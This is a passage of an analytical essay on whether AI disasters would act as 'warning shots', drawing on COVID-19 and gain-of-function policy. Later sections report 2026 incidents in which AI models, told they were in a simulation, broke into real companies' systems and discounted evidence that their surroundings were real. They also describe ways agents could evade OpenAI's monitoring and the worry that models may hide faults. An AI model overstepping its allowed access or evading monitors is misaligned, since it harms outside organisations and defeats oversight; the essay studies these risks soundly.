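This argument bears on only one of Carlsmith's three doubts. Stopping an experiment requires no new technique, and viruses do not learn to hide their failures from inspectors. The example therefore mainly tests whether governments are willing to stop something they know how to stop. With AI, governments would also face the other two difficulties.

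Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions despite being much smaller disasters. He also imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before people regained control by turning off the internet. He expected research bans to follow, and even threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought an AI was very unlikely to be capable of that much and no more.

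### Incompetence or wariness of new technology

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew different lessons from COVID-19 in a written debate in 2021. Yudkowsky's main guess was that governments would not react to AI in advance at all, just as they had not prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before people began to default. If governments did react, he expected something like the US Food and Drug Administration's decision to stop hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests while the official tests were giving bad results. He thought nobody could have predicted that particular mistake, but that it would not have surprised someone who expected astonishing incompetence. The most he thought attainable was the kind of cooperation the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to avoid nuclear war, which included a direct line between their leaders.

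Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested another lesson, that governments will readily restrict a new technology at enormous cost to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said that the hospitals' tests were well established, and that a government with the attitude Ngo described should have joined an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. Ngo answered that he was only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation, not predicting a good response. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast how severe the lockdowns would be. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them and had expected the virus to "rip through everything".

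In a later comment, Ngo added that opponents of new technology had held back nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering. He wrote that if they had been even roughly rational, they would have made a ban on gain-of-function research a priority, and that they had in fact won a ban, but it did not last. This suggests that an AI disaster might provoke a strong reaction that restricts harmless uses and misses the dangerous ones. In a separate write-up, Ngo expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID-19. He thought examples of misaligned AI would become more convincing as the problem got closer, but concluded that the measures he was considering would take more competence than he had first assumed.

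### Objections to the 2022 post

Soares wrote in October 2022 that people like him had achieved approximately nothing on pandemic policy despite "valiant effort". One reader replied that nobody in the discussion had pointed to a single campaign or policy paper. Another said that far more people in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Soares was addressing, were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that few of those interested in biological risk worked on gain-of-function research. A third said that a $30 billion preparedness package had dropped out of a US spending bill for lack of grassroots support, and that professional campaigners expect a major reform to take six to ten years.

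If so, two years without a ban proved little. But a warning shot does not by itself produce a reform that needs years of organised lobbying, so anyone counting on an AI disaster alone to bring about reform is still mistaken.

Soares had some sympathy for the idea that governments listen to senior advisers, and that the advisers he trusted were too junior in 2021. But he doubted that good advisers make much difference, and he thought anyone relying on them should explain why they would be so much more effective in 2041.

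Other readers thought a warning shot could work without governments, by persuading more researchers to work on alignment or AI companies to adopt safety techniques and slow down. A defender of Soares replied that he, too, had more hope for companies than for governments. Virologists provide a partial precedent. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily paused their experiments on making bird flu transmissible between mammals, but they resumed about a year later.

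Daniel Kokotajlo, whose definition of a warning shot had started the discussion in 2020, raised the objection that Soares's critics pressed hardest. He wrote that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. He wanted examples and tentatively offered two: the ban on biological weapons and the work to fix the Y2K computer bug before 2000. Another reader added nuclear non-proliferation, the taboo against chemical weapons, and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

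Nuclear weapons are the best of these examples, since governments wanted them far more than anyone wants gain-of-function research. But both superpowers also wanted to keep them from other countries, and had the leverage to do so. CFCs had good substitutes. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, commented on Ngo's write-up that the low military value of chemical weapons had been central to the agreement on them, and that some governments had used them since. He thought an AI ban would be much harder. Yudkowsky compared the effort required to a world war, although he became slightly more hopeful when Shulman pointed out that all the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain. These cases show that governments can hold back even when it is difficult, but mostly when powerful countries have their own reasons to want to.

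Kokotajlo himself put the remaining hope at perhaps 10 per cent. He also made a simpler point, that COVID-19 is just one example.

### How far one case should move a belief

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much one example can matter. Suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that governments generally respond adequately to warnings. If they do, there is still a 40 per cent chance of seeing no ban on gain-of-function research, because adequate governments sometimes fail. If they do not, the chance of seeing no ban is 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing no ban is

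(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 31 per cent.

The fall from 50 to 31 per cent is substantial, but it applies to AI only if governments are about equally competent in every field. Suppose there is only some chance that AI policy resembles pathogen policy in this respect, and that otherwise the pathogen case is no evidence about AI. The belief about AI is then an average of 31 and 50 per cent, with the 31 weighted by that chance.

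| Illustrative assumption | Belief that governments will respond adequately to AI, after no ban |
|---|---|
| Competence is the same in all fields | 31% |
| One chance in two that AI policy resembles pathogen policy | 40% |
| One chance in five that it does | 46% |
| Competence is the same, and a ban is so easy that adequate governments would fail to pass one only 10% of the time | 10% |

The last row is closest to Soares's reasoning. His conclusion depends on a ban on gain-of-function research being easy and on competence carrying over from one field to another. Kokotajlo objects that competence may not carry over. American policy since 2014 gives some evidence on whether the ban was easy.

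### What the United States did

The American government had restricted this research before COVID-19. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories that killed nobody, it paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. A minor scare had stopped some of the work within months, as Carlsmith's nuclear examples might suggest. In December 2017, two years before the pandemic, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

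No general ban followed COVID-19 for several years, so Soares had his facts right in 2021 and 2022. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that tightened oversight of research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

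The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, goes further than oversight. It prohibits federal funding for work that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Work that only might lead to one of them needs approval from an independent review body. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, the NIH director called this the first explicit prohibition.

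The prohibition has large gaps. It covers only federally funded work, and officials acknowledge that they would need a new law to stop the rest. A working group will "explore" further action on privately funded research. Purely computational design of new organisms is mostly exempt. Researchers declare for themselves whether their projects fall under the rules, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

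Much of the oversight system was still new or unfinished in late 2026. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body, 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions, and 16 January 2027 for the institutions' own review committees. In the meantime the 2025 suspension stayed in force, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept on hold the projects NIH had already flagged. There were 40, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the dispute over the rules. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

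The dispute suggests that Soares underestimated how hard a ban would be. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said in the feature that this policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement in which the American Society for Microbiology said the banned categories were so broad that the country would be less able to respond to outbreaks. Much of this opposition is to the breadth of the ban, not to stopping the riskiest experiments. But wherever a government draws the line, many more people than a handful of academics will have something to lose. Governments would face the same problem with AI, and it would probably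 be worse.

### International rules

Soares had asked whether governments would stop gain-of-function research "conclusively, world-wide", and they have not. The American policy only encourages other countries to stop, and no treaty forbids the work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons but permits peaceful research, and it has no inspectors. Shulman considered even the ban on weapons a complete failure, because the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to it. WHO's 2022 guidance on responsible research in the life sciences is voluntary, and the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 does not prohibit gain-of-function research.

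The United States will no longer fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", which include China. This keeps American money out of laboratories that the US government does not trust, but it does not require them to stop any research, and it may give American officials less influence over how those laboratories work.

### Correction or politics

Soares's prediction has held by the standard he set, since the research has not conclusively ended worldwide. His harsher claim in 2022, that efforts to improve policy had achieved approximately nothing, would be hard to defend now that the United States, which has the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has prohibited public funding of gain-of-function work. The policy came six and a half years after the outbreak, within the time his critics had said major reform takes.

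Politics also explains much of the timing. The change followed an election, and in April 2025, weeks before the executive order, the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. The order and the policy combined safety rules with restrictions on work in rival countries. Fear that AI could help people carry out biological attacks probably contributed too. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes an administration reviving biosecurity work because of this fear, years after cutting the departments responsible. A less prominent reform looks more like ordinary learning. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed extending its laboratory safety guidelines, which began with genetic engineering, to all biohazards, and asked for comments by 19 October.

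The American record is most fairly described as partial correction. The pandemic made people much more worried about laboratory accidents, and a change of government gave some of the most worried people the power to act. They adopted an executive policy, which a later president can withdraw as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 rules. Adequate governments are perhaps about as likely as inadequate ones to produce a slow, contested ban limited to one country. If so, this ban should change a belief about AI much less than the complete absence of a ban did in the calculation above.

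The unresolved origin of the virus makes the response harder to judge. As Huxiu's feature notes, some people think scientists may have engineered it, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. If it escaped from a laboratory, COVID-19 was a direct warning about gain-of-function research, and five years was a very long time to wait before suspending the funding. If it came from animals, the pandemic showed how much damage a new pathogen can do, but not that laboratories are likely to release one. The most direct precautions would concern the wildlife trade and farming, and the lack of a quick ban on the research would be weaker evidence that governments cannot learn. Soares can reply that the research is too dangerous in either case, but a government that believed the virus came from a market could have taken the warning seriously without thinking of laboratories first.

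## Pandemic reforms and AI incidents, 2025 to 2026

Beyond laboratory rules, governments responded to COVID-19 by trying to repair the system for detecting outbreaks, warning other countries and sharing vaccines. By late 2026 they had finished some of that work. During 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems, so early responses to AI warnings can now be compared with the responses to the pandemic.

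### What governments changed after COVID-19

The reform that has gone furthest is a revision of the International Health Regulations, the 2005 treaty on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The United States started the process in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals. The process drew more than 300 submissions, and in June 2024 WHO's member states agreed by consensus on a much smaller set of changes, which took effect in September 2025. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one it used for COVID-19. Each country must name a national authority to carry out the rules and build the capacity to prevent outbreaks as well as respond to them. A new committee of member states will help governments comply but cannot force them to, although low compliance was a large part of what went wrong with the 2005 version.

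The United States reversed its position before the amendments took effect, formally rejecting them on 18 July 2025 (Reuters, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Ten other countries also rejected the amendments, although seven of them were only waiting for parliamentary approval.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is more ambitious but much further from taking effect. Member states decided to negotiate it in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, according to a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026). The annex is meant to have countries quickly hand over samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop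 from them.

Negotiators have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreeing on a text. African governments insist that sharing benefits carry the same weight as sharing samples and data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their proposal, under which samples and data would stay in the country or region that supplied them, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Some negotiators think manufacturers could obtain the genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate replied that a sequence being available somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access to it. In September an EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation threatened to derail the whole agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

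The mood was better when the ninth round ended in November. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as reporting substantial progress, and negotiators plan three more rounds before a deadline in May 2027. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), the French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, warns that long talks lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start.

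The main dispute holding up the pandemic treaty is over who will get the medicines, not whether pandemics are dangerous. COVID-19 created the demand for a treaty, but it also caused much of this dispute by giving poorer countries good reason for distrust. Rich countries secured far more than their share of vaccines, and COVAX, the international scheme for distributing them fairly, fell short.

The United States is not taking part. It left WHO on 22 January 2026, and HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives the organisation's mishandling of COVID-19 as the first reason. In September 2026 it helped block a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness that was meant to pass by consensus. According to ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026), an Associated Press story, wars and AI had by then taken much of the attention that pandemics once received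 at the UN's annual gathering. The declaration passed in October by 153 votes to 3, but it is not binding. Governments conceded in a July draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), that the world was "still insufficiently prepared".

Others have reached similar verdicts. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) answers "yes and no" to whether the world is better prepared, because the progress is real but fragile and uneven. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which had warned of a respiratory pandemic in 2019, was blunter. Its May 2026 news release, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, declared that the world was not safer from pandemics. Scientific American quotes the Board's final report as concluding that reforms "have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk". These verdicts are compatible,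 because a country can have better plans than it had in 2019 and still be in more danger if outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, as the Board believes.

### Why some reforms went faster than others

Vaccine development is the clearest success. People were receiving the first COVID-19 vaccines by December 2020, after years without one for SARS or MERS. Since the pandemic, governments have done little on cheaper and duller measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment, planning in advance how to distribute vaccines, monitoring sewage for new viruses, and cleaning the air in public buildings with filters or ultraviolet light.

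One likely reason is that companies profit from selling vaccines and patients notice when a vaccine arrives, while nobody notices the infections that a school's air filter prevents. If AI follows the same pattern, fixes that developers can sell, such as better security software, will come sooner than fixes that require them to hold back.

*Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026) reports several explanations for the lost momentum from Nikki Ikani, who studies warnings and disasters at Leiden University and King's College London. Once a crisis passes, people get used to the remaining risk. Warnings from doctors and engineers lose their urgency as they move up through agencies that soften them and bundle them with other data. Some warnings also threaten powerful interests, such as intensive farming in the case of bird flu. Ikani thinks the pandemic made matters worse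 by turning health advice into a partisan issue.

Replying to a question on an online forum, *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning* (Peter, 2025), the risk researcher David Manheim blames timing. He thinks health organisations were so busy stopping the spread that they did not look beyond COVID-19 until about mid-2021, and that the opportunity had passed by the time anyone was seriously considering a treaty. It had not passed entirely, since governments later adopted both the amendments and the agreement. But with an earlier start, they might have settled the annex while ministers were still frightened.

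The US government cited COVID-19 as a reason for leaving WHO, so forgetting the pandemic does not explain the withdrawal. The memory of a disaster can influence politics for years and still lead governments to adopt opposing policies.

### What earlier shocks suggest

A study written for people who work on AI policy compares four earlier shocks to find conditions that help a shock lead to an international agreement. The four are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and COVID-19. The table applies the study's five conditions to each case.

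| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable institution already in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments' interests aligned | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solution ready to use | Only at home | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Result | No treaty | Two treaties within five months | Treaty in 1987 | Agreement adopted in 2025, not yet open for signature |

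COVID-19 clearly met two of the conditions. WHO already existed, and the harm reached every part of the world. Governments also had health regulations they could revise and soon had vaccines, but they had no agreed way to share the vaccines. They disputed the origin of the virus, and the United States and China distrusted each other. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency had the lawyers and nuclear experts to draft treaties quickly, and the Soviet Union was already a member. In the ozone case, the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes for CFCs and dropped its opposition to regulation.

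Four hand-picked cases cannot show how much each condition matters, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. Knowing how a case ended may also influence how someone judges its conditions. The selection favoured well-documented events that people in AI policy often mention, which leaves out shocks that people forgot because nothing came of them. Some agreements, including the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, needed no disaster.

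The cases do show that the size of a disaster does not by itself determine how fast governments agree, since COVID-19 killed far more people than either nuclear accident. Three Mile Island also shows that a warning can be useful without producing a treaty. American nuclear companies responded by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl that body served as the model for a worldwide association.

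### Blaming the wrong thing

Soares and Yudkowsky restated their case in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It includes the comparison with gain-of-function research, and its main addition is an argument about blame. They argue that a disaster people survive would almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than one capable of killing everyone, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

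Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that the real danger was bad people with AI, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, companies might say that a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick, and treat that as another reason to speed up.

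Soares and Yudkowsky admit that misplaced blame could also help their cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The outcome would depend more on who had a plan ready than on what the disaster showed.

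They also doubt that AI developers can learn from accidents as engineers do. When a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable cause in the wiring and redesigned the spacecraft. They write that AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

A 2026 LessWrong post by supporters of a halt to AI development raised similar worries and listed the conditions for a warning shot to work. The event must be likely to happen, early enough to leave time for a response, vivid, sudden and surprising. People must attribute it to AI and react with hostility to further AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Someone must also have a credible policy ready.

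According to the post, a pandemic caused with AI's help would be vivid and sudden but would fail on attribution and backlash. Proving that AI had helped to design a virus would be even harder than settling the origin of COVID-19. The company that ran the model might not have kept the conversations, or might not want to reveal them. Meanwhile, researchers would be using AI to develop treatments, which would make it look like part of the solution. A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to attribute to AI, but people might get used to such attacks as they gradually worsened, and might demand more AI for defence.

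Requiring a backlash sets a high bar. If an AI-assisted pandemic led governments to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, that would correct one danger, even if AI development continued as before. This response would fail the test only because the test is about stopping superintelligence.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems acted outside human control, a kind of warning that the post listed but did not assess. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta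 and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These incidents are easier to attribute to AI than an AI-assisted pandemic would be, because the companies themselves confirmed what their models had done, but they are much less vivid than a pandemic or a power cut. They also involve two faults. Engineers can fix the first, a configuration error that connected a test to the internet, without learning anything about AI. The second, the models' willingness to carry on despite the evidence, bears on the larger danger. Anthropic did not blame everything on the configuration error, so in this case it avoided the narrow reading that Soares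 and Yudkowsky feared. Diagnosing the behaviour is still easier than finding what in the training produced it.

### What followed

Some of the most concrete changes inside the companies had causes other than accidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a three-week test of how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitored its internal AI agents. The report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026), described several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI stated that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. This addresses a real weakness, and a deliberate search for faults, rather than an accident,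 appears to have been the immediate cause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The incidents may have influenced opinion inside the company, but on his account the delay was a precaution, so it does not prove that warning shots work. The delay's direct effect may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

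Members of the US Congress had proposed three major AI bills by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would not by itself make security tests safer. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing the cause of the 2026 incidents. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

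It is hard to tell how much the incidents contributed to these bills. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk. The lack of a law by December is weak evidence of failure, because Anthropic had made its first disclosure only four months earlier, and even the exceptionally fast treaties after Chernobyl took five months.

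Governments have responded mostly by agreeing to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, two of the three companies whose models had entered outside systems.

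The timing of both agreements and their attention to incidents suggest that such incidents influenced them, though that is an inference. Neither agreement corrects the behaviour of a model. Countries often find it easiest to agree to tell each other about accidents, because doing so requires little and does not stop anyone's work. The two Chernobyl treaties covered early notification and assistance, and neither made a reactor safer. Modest agreements can still lead to more substantial ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August.

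UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Such oversight could address the causes of AI incidents if governments gave the overseers access to models and the power to stop tests or training. The pandemic negotiations suggest that one year is optimistic. WHO had decades of experience and an existing treaty to build on, and its members still needed more than three years to produce an agreement that is not yet open for signature.

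### How a model differs from a virus

AI developers have advantages that health officials lacked with COVID-19. Developers can copy a model, run the same test hundreds of times, change the model's training and see whether the behaviour returns. They can also switch the model off if it has not spread beyond their computers. What one company learns about a fault may help others with similar systems, so an incident that does little harm could teach developers a great deal.

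But this depends on the fault staying visible. Although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, Carlsmith's warning still applies to more capable models, which may hide a fault that retraining seemed to remove. METR's findings show that monitoring can miss problems even when people are trying to catch them.

Commercial pressure to keep up with competitors, another of Carlsmith's concerns, makes the problem worse. The ability that made the 2026 incidents possible also helps people defend computer systems. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used Claude in a cyber operation, it argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence. That may well be true, and it is also a reason to keep building after almost any incident of this kind.
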